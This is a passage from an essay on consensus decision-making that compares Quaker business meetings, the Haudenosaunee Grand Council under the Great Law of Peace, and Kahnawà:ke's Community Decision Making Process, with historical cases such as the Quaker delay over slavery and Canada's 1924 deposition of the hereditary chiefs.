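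Clerks have no fixed rule for when to proceed if somebody will not stand aside. Sheeran found that the decision depended on whether the objection raised a serious principle, how urgent the matter was, how many people objected and how much the meeting respected them. Meetings were much more likely to delay than to proceed. One clerk said that, when time was short, he would ask, "May we record your objection and proceed?" If the objector still refused and seemed unreasonable, the clerk would decide according to the circumstances.

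In one committee, a respected member objected to every proposal on a subject after the group had rejected his own. The assistant clerk could not move the committee past his objections. When the regular clerk returned, he heard the objections but gave them less attention, and the committee soon moved on. Members might disagree about whether the clerk had shown good judgement or overruled the objector. Quakers in Britain put some of the responsibility on objectors, who "should be reluctant" to prevent a minute that the general body of the meeting feels to be right.

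A clerk considers more than the number of people on each side. Sheeran imagines a meeting in which fifteen people speak for a proposal, three speak against it and forty say almost nothing. The clerk has to consider who knows the subject, who spoke with conviction, whose judgement people trust and which of the forty may be unhappy. Howard Brinton, a Quaker writer, held that wiser and more experienced members should carry more weight. A Quaker meeting therefore deliberately violates the anonymity condition in May's theorem.

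### Influence without formal rank

Quakers call their most influential members "weighty Friends". In 1970 a committee proposed that Philadelphia Quakers examine their possessions and relationships for signs of racism. The meeting was divided for two sessions, and the clerk saw no agreement. Then a respected man who had not spoken at the first session said that he had kept the proposal beside his bed for a month, next to a book of Quaker testimonies, and had found no conflict between them. Opponents began discussing how to prevent misunderstandings, and the meeting approved the proposal.

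Sheeran also tells a less inspiring story, about a woman sitting next to him who told him her solution to a problem before the discussion began and said she would wait for the right moment. Once people were repeating themselves, she stood up and proposed it, and the meeting accepted it gratefully. There may have been nothing wrong with this, but her listeners could easily have mistaken good timing for a sudden insight into what the group wanted. Sheeran considered the tactic an abuse against which Quakers had little defence.

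A clerk, like an AI summariser, usually proposes the first wording of the group's conclusion. If the clerk announces a conclusion early, people with doubts may each assume they are the only one. After one meeting, a woman said she had thought the sense of the meeting was completely different until the clerk stated it. Sheeran had also read it differently, and wondered how many others had done the same without saying so.

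Sheeran concluded that abuse of power was rare, mainly because clerks restrained themselves. This conclusion calls for some caution because he was looking for a method that Catholic groups could learn from, and he visited only about ten of Philadelphia's ninety-nine local meetings. He also admits that he often could not tell whether an influential speaker had planned an intervention, so abuse may have been more common than it seemed to him.

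Allen's more recent research in Britain gives a better idea of who acquires weight. He interviewed twenty Quakers in the north of England, ran half-day workshops with eight local groups of five to twelve people, and drew on his own involvement in two meetings. Several interviewees associated weighty Friends with headmistresses, doctors and other professionals. People also gained influence by knowing Quaker procedure, quoting Quaker writers or having served on many committees. Retired people had an advantage because they had time to attend. Allen suggests that generous donors may have influence too, though he calls this speculative. The interviews suggest that a body without formal ranks can reproduce the social ranks around it. They cannot show how often a weighty Friend changes a decision, and Allen does not present them as a systematic analysis.

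Quakers can find power awkward to discuss. One of Allen's interviewees described it as "lurking in the background". Kline watched a Scottish meeting over an extended period. He later became the warden of a meeting house, and showed an early draft of his thesis to members for comment. Allen quotes his description of an ethos that "abhors individually held power, yet appreciates personal experience". A member whose experience impresses people can easily acquire the power that the group dislikes.

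The main safeguard against such a hierarchy is turnover in office. Quakers in Britain make most appointments for one or three years and discourage anyone from holding a post for more than six years in a row. A nominations committee proposes names, and many meetings replace a third of that committee every year to prevent an inner circle from forming. Clerks should also remember that the person with the best general judgement may not be the one they most need to hear on a particular subject. These measures do not remove the influence of a weighty Friend who holds no office.

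By controlling the agenda, a clerk can also keep a subject out of discussion without openly refusing it. Quakers in Britain tell clerks not to settle matters that belong to the meeting, and to consult experienced members when in doubt. A clerk with a strong personal involvement in a decision should let someone else clerk that item. Members can usually raise other business, but Allen points out that this tends to come at the end of a meeting lasting several hours, when people are tired or have left.

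Elizabeth Molina-Markham recorded Quaker business meetings and argued that shared silence plays an active part in their decisions, because it gives people time to reconsider and can express agreement. But silence can also hide a conflict instead of resolving it. Allen writes that saying nothing may look properly Quaker while concealing resistance. Sheeran heard clerks worry about people who stay quiet in the meeting and "erupt" after it. In earlier research on an Indiana meeting that employed a pastor, Kline saw a long-running tension over the pastor's authority come into the open during a review of his pay.

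Under the rules, silence does not necessarily mean consent. After a disagreement, a clerk should give the people who objected time to say whether they can now accept the minute. Some clerks invite quiet members by name to speak. When Pendle Hill chose a new director, the clerk announced that the board agreed and heard no objection, but still went round the room asking each of the board's sixty members. Meetings can also hold a "threshing meeting", where people air a disagreement without having to decide anything.

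### Slavery and the cost of waiting

In April 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, outside Philadelphia, signed a protest against slavery. They asked how Christians could buy and sell people when they would not want to be treated that way themselves. Their monthly meeting thought the matter too weighty to decide and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it to the Yearly Meeting. The Yearly Meeting declined to give a judgement because the question had "so general a relation to many other parts". It banned slaveholding in 1776, eighty-eight years after the protest.

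| Year | What Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did |
|---|---|
| 1688 | Declined to judge the Germantown protest |
| 1696 | Advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves |
| 1716 | Asked members to avoid buying newly imported slaves, but as a caution and not a censure |
| 1758 | Excluded members who bought or sold slaves from business meetings, and sent Friends to visit slaveholders |
| 1776 | Told local meetings to disown (expel) members who refused to free their slaves |

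The need for unity explains at most part of the delay. The historian Jean Soderlund estimated that about 70% of the Yearly Meeting's leaders owned slaves between 1681 and 1705, so a majority vote among them would probably not have banned slavery either. Quaker leaders also made it harder for opponents of slavery to be heard. In 1738 Philadelphia Quakers disowned Benjamin Lay, who had published a book denouncing slaveholders without getting it approved by the committee that vetted Quaker writings.

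The case for blaming the method is stronger by the mid-1750s, when only about 10% of the leaders owned slaves. John Woolman, a New Jersey tailor who had spent years persuading slaveholders in person, wrote in his journal that nobody at the 1758 meeting openly defended slaveholding in general. Some members worried about upsetting others. Others used patience, which Quakers valued as a way of finding God's will, as a reason to avoid acting on it, suggesting that God might eventually open a way to free the slaves. Woolman replied that they already knew their duty, and warned them against "still waiting for some extraordinary means".

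The slow approach had advantages. The members who made the decision also had to carry it out, and visitors spent years persuading slaveholders one household at a time. By the mid-1780s few Philadelphia Quakers still held slaves. Pennsylvania's legislature, which decided by majority, passed an abolition law in 1780 that freed nobody immediately. It applied to children born after it passed, and could keep them in service until they were twenty-eight. An earlier Quaker ban might also have driven slaveholders out of the Society before anyone could persuade them.

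But in 1776 the Quakers finally reached unity by expelling the slaveholders who still disagreed, which they could have done decades earlier. The delay is hard to defend as simply necessary for unity, since it did the most harm to enslaved people, who had no voice in the meeting. A group that waits until all its members are comfortable may be cruel to people outside it, even while being considerate to its members.

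### Who chooses the clerk?

The same Yearly Meeting split in 1827. One side followed Elias Hicks, a Long Island farmer and preacher who placed inward experience of God above the authority of scripture. The other side, known as the Orthodox, thought he was abandoning essential Christian beliefs. The split also partly divided wealthy Philadelphians from country people. Sheeran attributes it in part to a clerk who called on city businessmen far more often than on farmers because he thought the businessmen had more important things to say.

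In April 1827, representatives of the regional meetings gathered to nominate a clerk. The existing clerk, Samuel Bettle, was Orthodox. Many representatives wanted to replace him with his assistant, John Comly, who sympathised with Hicks's supporters. The representatives could not agree, so Bettle stayed on, as was the custom. Hicks's supporters met separately that week, and in October they held their own Yearly Meeting. Roughly two thirds of the members joined them.

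Quaker procedure offered no good way to settle this dispute. Normally the clerk judges the sense of the meeting, but here the meeting disagreed about who the clerk should be. Letting Bettle decide would have made him the judge of his own appointment. Keeping him in office by default had much the same result, because the Orthodox side got the position without having to show that the meeting supported him. Comly would probably have won a vote, but a vote might not have kept the two sides together, since they also disagreed about what a Quaker had to believe.

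The separation led to lawsuits over property. In New Jersey, a court awarded a disputed school fund to the Orthodox side. The chief justice reasoned that because Quakers did not decide by counting heads, the other side's larger numbers did not settle which was the true Yearly Meeting. The two Philadelphia Yearly Meetings reunited only in 1955.

A meeting can use assistant clerks, short terms and an open nominations process to make such disputes less likely. If members lose confidence in a clerk, they can challenge the minutes or end the appointment. These remedies all rely on members trusting somebody to judge what the meeting wants, so the Quaker method has very few other ways to settle a dispute when two organised factions no longer trust the same person.

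### Meeting more often

Delaying a decision, like blocking it, favours the existing arrangement. One of Sheeran's interviewees predicted that some problems would be solved only after "a good Quaker funeral or two". Quakers in Britain warn clerks that delay can be the lazy option, but recommend it when people are exhausted, need more information or want time to think. Between meetings, respected members may also visit an objector to find out what the problem is. Often the group can then change a minor part of the proposal, or the objector feels understood and stands aside.

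Delay is a particular problem for a body that meets once a year. One clerk complained to Sheeran that when the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting postponed a decision, it lost momentum, started over the next year and stopped in the same place. In Britain, a representative body called Meeting for Sufferings dealt with some national business between Yearly Meetings. Quakers set it up in the 1670s to help persecuted members.

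British Quakers decided in 2024 to replace this arrangement. Quakers in Britain's *Yearly Meeting of the Religious Society of Friends (Quakers) in Britain* (2026), the minutes of that year's sessions, records that Meeting for Sufferings formally ended in May and its functions passed to Yearly Meeting. Yearly Meeting will now normally meet four times a year, and Central England Quakers' *Preparation for Yearly Meeting and beyond* says any Quaker may attend. The first of the new one-day sessions took place in Manchester and online on 18 July 2026. It considered how people who worship mainly online might become members, and asked for proposals that it hoped to discuss in February 2027, according to Quakers in Britain's *July Yearly Meeting* (2026).

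More frequent meetings shorten the wait when Quakers cannot agree, and open attendance lets more people take part. They also make the new Agenda Planning Committee important, since this small group decides whether and when an issue is ready for Yearly Meeting. As an experiment, the committee will accept written minutes from any Quaker business meeting in Britain that has a clerk and can keep up a correspondence with it, which gives local groups another way to propose subjects to it.

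## The Haudenosaunee Grand Council

The Haudenosaunee Confederacy separates the people who deliberate from the people who appoint them. Its Grand Council consists of male chiefs, but women called clan mothers choose the chiefs, warn them when they go wrong and can take away their titles. Quakers who lose confidence in their clerk, by contrast, have nobody outside the meeting to turn to.

The Confederacy began as a league of five nations in what is now New York State: the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca. The Tuscarora joined in the early eighteenth century. English speakers long called all of them the Iroquois. Their founding law is the Great Law of Peace, or Kayanerenkó:wa. It includes the story of how a man known as the Peacemaker ended a time of war among the nations, probably in the fourteenth or fifteenth century, and the rules he gave them. Speakers recite it from memory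 with the help of wampum, strings and belts of shell beads. A recital that a journalist for The Walrus attended in 2019 took nine days. Tellings differ, so no single text is the definitive account of how the council works.

### Chiefs and clan mothers

The council has fifty titles, which outlive the men who hold them. Brad Powless, in *Little Hills and Beautiful Basket*, a children's story about a council at Onondaga, gives the number for each nation. The chiefs sit in three groups, or benches:

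| Bench | Nations | Chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| Elder Brothers | Mohawk (9), Seneca (8) | 17 |
| Younger Brothers | Oneida (9), Cayuga (10) | 19 |
| Firekeepers | Onondaga (14) | 14 |

The Tuscarora have no chiefs among the fifty, and raise matters through the Cayuga.

Each chief's title belongs to a clan, a large family that traces descent through mothers. The Haudenosaunee Confederacy's *Confederacy Structure* explains that when a chief dies, his clan mother selects a candidate and presents him for approval to her nation, then a brother nation, then the rest of the Grand Council. A chief holds his title for life if he behaves properly. If he acts selfishly, the clan mother warns him, and if he continues, she removes his antlers, the symbol of his office. Only the Tadodaho, the Onondaga chief who presides over the council, has no clan mother. The other Onondaga chiefs choose him after hearing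 the advice of all forty-nine other chiefs.

Murphy's *About the Iroquois Constitution* reproduces the English version of the Great Law that Arthur Parker, an archaeologist at the New York State Museum, published in 1916. In Parker's version, a chief receives three warnings before a war chief deposes him on the women's orders, and the other chiefs must approve the removal. The war chief carries messages and complaints but takes no part in the council's debates. If the chiefs as a body ignore every warning, the men of the nations can remove them all or club them to death. The women's power is also limited, because their male relatives can put forward a rival candidate and a family that refuses to fill a title loses it to a sister family.

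These rules give the council a protection against bribery that the Polish Sejm lacked. A chief who held up agreement for private reasons would have to answer to his clan mother, who could replace him. This works only if she notices the problem and is willing to act, perhaps against a close relative.

In Parker's version, the council may not sit for ten days after a chief dies. The Onondaga join the Elder Brothers for mourning, and the side that has not lost a chief consoles the other with thirteen strings of wampum. The chiefs install a successor only after this condolence ceremony, so neither side can fill its own vacancies without the other's help. The ceremony repeats an episode from the founding story, in which the Peacemaker consoled Hiawatha, whose daughters had all died, before the two of them set out to unite the nations.

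### How a matter crosses the fire

In Powless's story, the Mohawks have met bearded strangers who arrived in large ships, and want to know whether to drive them away or talk to them. Onondaga runners carry wampum to the other nations to call a council. The Tadodaho gives thanks for the natural world and asks whether the council will hear the Mohawks. That question has to go to all three benches before a Mohawk may say anything about the ships. A girl watching asks why they don't just let the Mohawks talk, and her clan mother says the leaders need to be of one mind at every step.

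The Mohawks and Senecas, known as the Elder Brothers, normally consider a matter first. The chiefs of each nation have to agree among themselves, and then the two nations have to agree with each other. A speaker sends their view across the council fire to the Oneidas and Cayugas, the Younger Brothers, who go through the same two stages and send it back. If the Younger Brothers have changed nothing, the Elder Brothers pass it to the Onondaga firekeepers. In the story, the Younger Brothers recommend peace talks and add that the council should make a wampum belt to record any agreement. The Elder Brothers accept this, the firekeepers confirm it, and the chiefs go home to tell their people.

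Because of this order, a chief with doubts first raises them with the seven to thirteen other chiefs of his own nation rather than in front of all fifty. Parker's version has chiefs confer in a low tone within their own group and forbids them to question the whole council during a discussion. It also assigns three of the nine Mohawk chiefs to listen to the other six and point out errors or irregularities. If a matter threatens the nations with ruin, the chiefs must put the decision to the people.

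The sources disagree about what happens at the end. *Indian Time*, a newspaper in the Mohawk community of Akwesasne, printed a detailed account of council procedure in instalments, including Indian Time's *The Message of the Kayanerekowa*, which differs from the other two on the firekeepers' power:

| | Haudenosaunee Confederacy | Parker's version | Indian Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides agree | The firekeepers confirm the decision, and may object only if it conflicts with the Great Law | The firekeepers confirm it; if they refuse, the two sides can reconsider and overrule them | The firekeepers give final confirmation |
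| The two sides disagree | The firekeepers make the final decision | The firekeepers decide as they see fit | The matter goes no further until both sides approve |

The second row matters more because the accounts differ on whether the council needs full consensus. In the first two, the Onondaga have a casting vote over the other four nations, so the council can decide without full consensus. In the third, every nation has to agree. Powless's account is closer to the third. He writes that a bench may disagree and restart the process, but must give a good reason.

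Parker's version limits the casting vote. The Onondaga chiefs, who are the firekeepers, must be unanimous, and one of them only listens to the debate and refuses to confirm a decision that isn't. If any firekeeper is absent, the rest can decide only small matters. The council also may not pass a measure over the Mohawks' protest, which is hard to reconcile with the firekeepers deciding as they see fit. The casting vote may have existed mainly to encourage the two sides to settle, or practice may have varied. The written accounts don't record how often the firekeepers used it.

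### Restating and building

*Indian Time* quotes Joseph-François Lafitau, a French Jesuit missionary of the early eighteenth century, on how speakers addressed the council. Each speaker summarized the proposal and all the reasons earlier speakers had given for and against it before giving his own opinion. Lafitau thought that by the end the council had weighed almost every reason. The Pluralism Project's *Haudenosaunee Iroquois Religion and Politics* describes the same practice today, in which a representative repeats what the other side said before responding.

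Restating the other side's reasons makes a speaker listen and lets the other side hear whether he has understood. It also helped council members remember the debate, since they kept no written minutes. Nobody has tested whether the practice led to better decisions, and Lafitau was only one observer. An AI mediator could accurately summarize both sides' reasons in seconds, but then the people who disagree would not have to restate each other's reasons themselves.

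The Elder Brothers often send only part of a proposal across the fire, for the Younger Brothers to confirm and add to. In Powless's story, the Younger Brothers contribute the wampum belt. *Indian Time* contrasts this practice with the British Parliament, where the government introduces a nearly finished bill, the opposition attacks it, and a series of votes produces winners and losers. People who have supplied part of a plan have less reason to feel that the other side defeated them.

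Indian Time's *A Continuation of the Great Law of Peace* (2022) describes councils that last for days or weeks, sometimes because people are still travelling to them. At these councils, speakers continue until they have finished, and it is improper to name or point at anybody. Outsiders could mistake this courtesy for agreement. The missionary Louis Hennepin complained that his listeners always told him he was right and then believed what they pleased.

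The Haudenosaunee had clearer signals than Hennepin realised. In the 1790s a spokesman for nations further west accused them of questionable dealings with the United States and threw his wampum at the Senecas' feet. The Haudenosaunee replied that he had spoken "a little too roughly" and that they would move away to consult. A Seneca chief known as the Farmer's Brother hung the wampum down his back, which meant they were considering the message but had not accepted it. They returned an hour later with an explanation. A group that relies on silence or politeness to show agreement needs a similar way to show that it is still considering a proposal.

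### The council fire goes out

When the American Revolution began in 1775, the Confederacy's policy was to stay neutral, but its nations disagreed. According to Wakathahionni's *Let each nation be responsible for its own members*, the Mohawks favoured war, the Onondagas wanted neutrality, the Senecas and Cayugas were lukewarm towards both sides, and the Oneidas and Tuscaroras sympathised with the colonists. There were also divisions within nations. The Confederacy could declare war only if every nation agreed, and council after council failed to reach agreement.

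Britain and the colonists had each gained influence with particular nations. William Johnson, who managed Britain's relations with the northern nations until he died in 1774, spoke Mohawk, had children with Mohawk women and mentored Joseph Brant (Thayendanegea), who became a Mohawk war leader. Samuel Kirkland, a Protestant missionary, had worked among the Oneidas since 1766 and gave them tools, schooling, and food when they needed it. The National Park Service's *The Oneida in the American Revolution* adds that the Oneidas resented Johnson for pushing a treaty boundary deep into their land.

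By January 1777 these men's successors and allies were competing openly. *Oriskany* (Bilharz, 2009), an ethnographic report for the National Park Service, says that Kirkland told the Six Nations the Americans were satisfied with their neutrality, gave each nation a barrel of rum, and passed intelligence to George Washington. Meanwhile, the British agent John Butler was reportedly offering a war hatchet to Haudenosaunee visitors at Fort Niagara.

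An Onondaga chief sent word to the American commander at Fort Stanwix that ninety people had died at Onondaga, including three principal chiefs, probably of smallpox. He said that the central council fire "is extinguished", but that the Onondagas would still do what they could for peace. Crytzer (2020) writes in *Longhouse Lost* that ninety chiefs died, but the message that Bilharz quotes doesn't support this, and the Grand Council had only fifty titles.

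In a letter of 25 January, *Samuel Kirkland to Gen. Schuyler*, Kirkland reported that Butler had invited chiefs and leading warriors to Niagara for early February. He thought the three Oneidas invited were the nation's only pro-British chiefs. At a later council in Oswego, the Seneca war leader Cornplanter warned the warriors that "War is war Death is death", and they were still divided afterwards, according to ICT.

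On 6 August 1777, near the Oneida village of Oriska, warriors fighting for Britain, most of them Senecas and Mohawks, ambushed an American militia column that Oneidas were marching with. After the battle of Oriskany, Britain's allies sent the Oneidas a tomahawk as a declaration of war, and Brant's men destroyed Oriska. Oneidas attacked Mohawk settlements in return. In 1779 Washington sent an army that burned forty settlements and destroyed 160,000 bushels of corn. The Indigenous Values Initiative says Washington meant to break the Confederacy's power whether its people were allies, enemies or neutral.

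Crytzer puts much of the blame on the deaths, because without a council fire the nations were free to act alone. The rules in Parker's version make this plausible. If a missing firekeeper prevents the council from deciding anything important, three deaths are enough to stop it, and gathering people for a condolence during an epidemic is risky. But the nations had already disagreed, and Butler was already recruiting, before the epidemic took away the place where they might have restrained one another.

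One could also call 1777 a failure of consensus, since the chiefs never found a policy that everyone would follow. The Indigenous Values Initiative disputes this, saying that the Grand Council did decide to stay neutral and that Brant refused to abide by the decision. If so, the weakness was in enforcement, because the chiefs had no army or police to stop warriors who wanted to fight.

According to Wakathahionni, Brant proposed that each nation choose its own path. The principle suited him because he wanted to fight for Britain, but it also had some basis in the Confederacy's design. Each nation kept its own council fire, and Bilharz argues that ties to different outside powers had often been useful because they gave the nations a choice of alliances in a crisis. This design can explain why Oneidas and Senecas chose different allies, but it does not excuse their killing each other, which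 the Great Law was meant to end. Haudenosaunee people whom Bilharz consulted regarded Oriskany as a place where events contrary to the Great Law had occurred.

The best explanation seems to combine these accounts. The nations were free to differ about the war, but when the council fire went out they lost their main way of keeping those differences from turning violent. Failure to agree in the Polish Sejm kept the state from raising an army, but at Onondaga it prevented only joint action, and warriors could still go to war without the council. A unanimity rule preserves the status quo only if members cannot act alone. Majority rule might not have helped much either. Most of the nations eventually sided with Britain, so the Oneidas might have had to choose between fighting for a side they opposed and leaving the Confederacy.

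### Canada replaces the chiefs

After the war, many Haudenosaunee who had supported Britain settled on the Grand River, in what is now Ontario, and kept a council of hereditary chiefs there. By about 1900, the council's Christian members and its followers of the traditional Longhouse religion had overcome their differences well enough to run the territory effectively, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Deskaheh (Levi General)*.

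Conscription and a 1920 law that let Canada remove a person's Indian status without consent made relations with the government much worse. In 1921 the council wanted to send someone to England to argue that the Six Nations were Britain's allies, not its subjects. In a popular vote, a doctor named J. A. Miller won 293 votes, David Hill won 252 and Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief, won 107. The council sent Deskaheh because the Longhouse people distrusted anybody outside their faith. Choosing him reassured a wary minority, but it overrode the vote and raised the profile of a divisive leader. By December 1922 Frederick Loft, a Mohawk who had founded a national Indigenous organisation, was complaining to the prime minister that Deskaheh acted like a "dictator" and had no mandate.

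Deskaheh took the case to the League of Nations in 1923. Canada appointed a lawyer to investigate the government of the reserve, and Deskaheh's supporters boycotted the hearings. The lawyer recommended an elected council. In 1924 the government deposed the hereditary council without consulting the community. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Six Nations of the Grand River*, police removed the hereditary council from the council house, and Duncan Campbell Scott, the official in charge of Indian affairs, helped arrange an election. Few people voted in it.

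Some people at Grand River wanted elections. Two Row Times, a Haudenosaunee newspaper, traces local pressure for an elected system back to the early 1880s, and Haudenosaunee soldiers serving in France petitioned for one in 1917. The change was still a case of capture, because Canada, an outside state, imposed the new council while the old one was challenging Canadian authority abroad, and doing so deprived Deskaheh of his right to speak for the Six Nations. Canada could ignore the chiefs' rules because it decided which council to recognise, whereas foreign powers in Poland had to work through the parliament's own rules.

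The hereditary council never dissolved itself. Lynda Powless, editor of *Turtle Island News*, recounts in *SPECIAL: 100 Years: Canada's Failed Coup d'état* (2024) that police removed its supporters from the council house again in 1959, and that the chiefs have since recovered the building. Mohawk chief Allen MacNaughton marked the centenary there. Evans reports in *SPECIAL: 100 Years: Imposed governance system "took away" part of Haudenosaunee identity* that MacNaughton said the council's traditions and structure had eroded, especially in how people get information.

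Both councils still claim to act for the community. The Turtle Island News editorial *A failed coup d'etat* (2024) finds it ironic that the elected council seeks compensation for land whose history goes back to negotiations in the 1700s, long before that council existed. In June 2026 the elected council agreed to join a lawsuit against the chiefs' development arm, which collects fees from projects on land the Six Nations claim. A local men's group brought the suit to get an account of the money. According to Lynda Powless's *Haudenosaunee Confederacy says Six Nations Elected Council "crossing the line"* (2026), the chiefs answered that audits were already public.

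Two months later, the elected council signed an agreement with the city of Brantford over disputed land. Lynda Powless (2026) reports in *Haudenosaunee Confederacy Chiefs Council did not approve…* that the chiefs said they had neither authorised nor seen the agreement. The two Quaker Yearly Meetings after 1827 had a similar problem, since neither accepted a procedure that could decide which was legitimate. Another election would not settle the question of legitimacy at Grand River, because people who reject the elected council may refuse to vote.

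### What outsiders leave out when they borrow

A facilitator could easily copy the three benches, or ask people to restate each other's reasons, but Haudenosaunee writers describe these as parts of something larger. In *Kayanerenkó:wa* (2018), the Six Nations lawyer Kayanesenh Paul Williams presents the Great Law as a working legal system. Slaw's *Thursday Thinkpiece Kayanerenkowa the Great Law of Peace* (2019) contrasts that system with law based on property and majority rule. Williams calls the thanksgiving that opens every council "the beginning of being of one mind", so on his account a facilitator who dropped it as a formality would leave out the first step of the decision.

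Kinship matters in a similar way. In Parker's version, members of a clan count as relatives even if they belong to different nations, so a chief may be addressing relatives across the fire. He also knows that when a chief on his own side dies, the other side will come to console them. Strangers on a panel who restate each other's views and never meet again have much less reason to care whether they did it fairly.

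How outsiders learn of these practices has also caused anger. Thomas Deer, a volunteer at the Mohawk longhouse in Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, told a journalist from The Walrus about a researcher who disrupted a funeral to interview the mourners. The journalist, who is Secwepemc and St'át'imc, took no notes during the recital of the Great Law, out of respect for his hosts. Audra Simpson, a scholar from Kahnawà:ke, uses the term "ethnographic refusal" for declining to share such knowledge, which governments have often used to control Indigenous peoples.

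A written description therefore gives a software developer neither permission nor enough understanding to reproduce a council. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020), a collection by contributors from many Indigenous communities, warns against treating their traditions as one perspective and says that reading it is no substitute for lasting relationships with particular communities. The Haudenosaunee tradition does allow change. The Great Law has a procedure for amendments, called "adding to the rafters", and Kahnawà:ke has adapted older practice in its Community Decision Making Process.

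## Kahnawà:ke's Community Decision Making Process

Kahnawà:ke, a Mohawk community of about 7,700 residents across the St Lawrence River from Montreal, has tried to open the Grand Council's procedure to everybody. Its Community Decision Making Process keeps three groups that pass a question between them, but fills them with whoever comes to the meeting. Any adult on the community's registry can ask for a new law and then help decide its contents. The organisers publish minutes and notices, so outsiders can follow its hearings much more closely than Grand Council meetings.

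The most detailed account is Horn-Miller's *What Does Indigenous Participatory Democracy Look Like?* (2013). She comes from Kahnawà:ke and coordinated the process, so she had reason to want it to succeed, but she is open about the complaints about it.

The elected Mohawk Council of Kahnawà:ke comes from the band council system that Canada applied there in 1889. At community consultations in 1979, residents said they wanted to return to traditional government. In 1995 the council assigned lawmaking to a commission of court staff, justices of the peace and local police, who would also enforce and interpret the laws. Residents objected to this arrangement and to having so little say. The council's staff then designed a process with fourteen phases and an assembly of 21 bodies. After consulting about 100 employees of local organisations and various interest groups between 2005 and 2007, they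 cut it to three phases: informing the community, drafting the law at hearings, and enacting it.

The elected chiefs still enact every law. The Kahnawà:ke Legislative Commission's *What is the Community Decision Making and Review Process (CDMRP)?*, which uses the current name, presents the process as a step towards the traditional government that residents asked for.

### How a hearing works

The organisers divide attendees into three groups. Each group has a facilitator, a minute-taker and a resource person, and appoints a speaker. The first group talks until it agrees on a position, and its speaker stands to state it. The second group discusses that position, and its speaker replies that the group agrees, disagrees or wants to add something. The two groups continue this way until they agree.

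Meanwhile, the third group listens and holds its own discussion. It can send questions to a lead facilitator, who puts them to all three groups. Once the first two groups agree, the third group's speaker says whether the group accepts their decision. If it doesn't, the issue returns to the first group with any additions from the third, and the exchange starts again. The third group's role is roughly that of the Onondaga firekeepers, except that it cannot settle a dispute between the other two.

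In Horn-Miller's account, a person who thinks a decision would harm the community has a duty to suggest an alternative or help find a solution. The group considers the suggestion. If the group reaches the same decision, the minute-taker records the dissent, and the dissenter is asked to consent anyway. Horn-Miller does not explain what happens if the dissenter refuses.

The duty to offer an alternative discourages people from simply obstructing, but it also favours a bad proposal when nobody has a better one. In December 2013 fourteen people met to define "great-grandparent" for the law on who belongs to the community. Some opposed using blood quantum, a measure of how much of a person's ancestry counts as Indigenous. According to the Mohawk Council of Kahnawà:ke's *No consensus reached in Membership Law Community Consultation* (2013), they could not think of an acceptable alternative, and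 both groups at the meeting concluded there seemed to be no other option. But someone can be right that a criterion is unjust without knowing what should replace it, and Quakers do not require an objector to offer a replacement.

A harder case arose in June 2026, when seventeen people met to decide whether to amend the law on council elections. One of them refused to consent, arguing that the clan system should make such decisions. Kahnawà:ke Legislative Services' draft minutes, *MCK Election Law Community Consultation Mandate Meeting* (2026), record that a disruption followed, someone asked the member to leave, and the meeting then approved the plan. The minutes do not describe the disruption, so the member may have been asked to leave because of conduct rather than dissent. But the member had proposed replacing the whole procedure, which a meeting called to discuss election rules had no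 way to consider.

### Three routes to a law

Each request for a law goes to the council's lawyers, who classify it as Type I or Type II. Type I laws affect the whole community. Residents set the mandate for these at a hearing by deciding whether to have the law, what it is for and what it should cover. Type II laws are regulatory, financial or administrative, or affect only one part of the community. The chiefs set the mandate for these, and residents comment on drafts at two public readings.

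Horn-Miller says that letting the chiefs set the mandate stops an interest group from writing a law in its own favour, because the chiefs speak for people whom the law doesn't directly affect. Many residents have asked the organisers to abolish the Type II route, since they don't trust the chiefs with that decision either.

The third route is for urgent laws, which respond to an immediate threat to the community's security or collective rights. Residents confirm that the matter is urgent, and the law then goes through the Type I or Type II steps faster. To stop anyone from using urgency to avoid proper discussion, the rules void an urgent law that does not go through a further check within a year. Horn-Miller writes that the community must review the law within that year, but in her flowchart the regular process only has to start by then.

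The difference between the urgent and regular processes mattered for the Residency Law, which decides who may live in Kahnawà:ke. According to The Eastern Door's *Residency hearings concluded, registrar coming*, the council wanted the law because a federal bill was about to restore Indian status to descendants of women who had lost it by marrying non-Indigenous men. The law entered the urgent process in January 2017, and the council enacted it 29 months later, on 17 June 2019. The Kahnawà:ke Legislative Coordinating Commission's *Kahnawake Residency Law to enter 'regular' Community Decision Making Process* (2020) reports that the chief responsible for the law, Kahsennenhawe Sky-Deer, signed the request for the regular process on 17 June 2020.

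Residents did not set the mandate for the regular review until February 2026, and the hearings ended that June, seven years after the law passed. The pandemic explains only part of the delay. In 2019, Sky-Deer told *The Eastern Door* that the community would go through the law "in its entirety" after a year. But the mandate in the Kahnawà:ke Legislative Commission's *Community Gives Mandate for Kahnawà:ke Residency Law* (2026) focused on a short list of revisions, including definitions, outdated references and the confidentiality of people who make complaints.

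The clause therefore set a deadline for filing a request, and the law stayed in force while the request was pending. A stronger clause would end an urgent law automatically unless a regular hearing had approved it by a fixed date.

### Time and turnout

The first law to go through the process was the Justice Act, which provides for the community's courts. Settling its mandate took six hearings over five months. The first hearing under the process was in September 2009, and the act had passed by June 2015. According to the website of the Kahnawà:ke Legislative Commission, which runs the process, the Membership Law was enacted in 2018, more than five years after its first consultation meeting, and its first hearing phase took eighteen meetings.

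Parts of the process have since become faster. In 2015 the commission proposed replacing the third hearing with a formal reading, and the Kahnawà:ke Legislative Commission's *How the process works* now lists two hearings and a reading. Residents began commenting on changes to the Election Law in January 2024 and reached consensus on 20 March. The council enacted the changes on 2 April, according to the Kahnawà:ke Legislative Commission's *Mohawk Council of Kahnawake Election Law Amendments Enacted* (2024).

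Attendance is a more persistent problem. The following figures are not a complete series, but they give an idea of the numbers:

| Date | Law under discussion | Community members present |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Membership Law | 14 |
| April 2014 | Election Law | About 25 |
| May 2019 | Residency Law | 3 |
| 11 June 2026 | Election Law | 17 |
| 17 June 2026 | Residency Law | 10 |

The largest of these meetings drew only about one resident in 300. Three people came to the May 2019 meeting, which was held to discuss a single change to the definition of Indigenous ancestry. The law then moved to its next stage.

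Hearings need at least ten participants. In January 2024 the Kahnawà:ke Legislative Commission admitted that recent ones had fallen short, and began asking people to register in advance and offering them food. Under its *Modification to Community Decision Making & Review Process Hearings* (2024), a draft would "be considered acceptable to the community" and proceed if a second attempt also failed to attract ten people.

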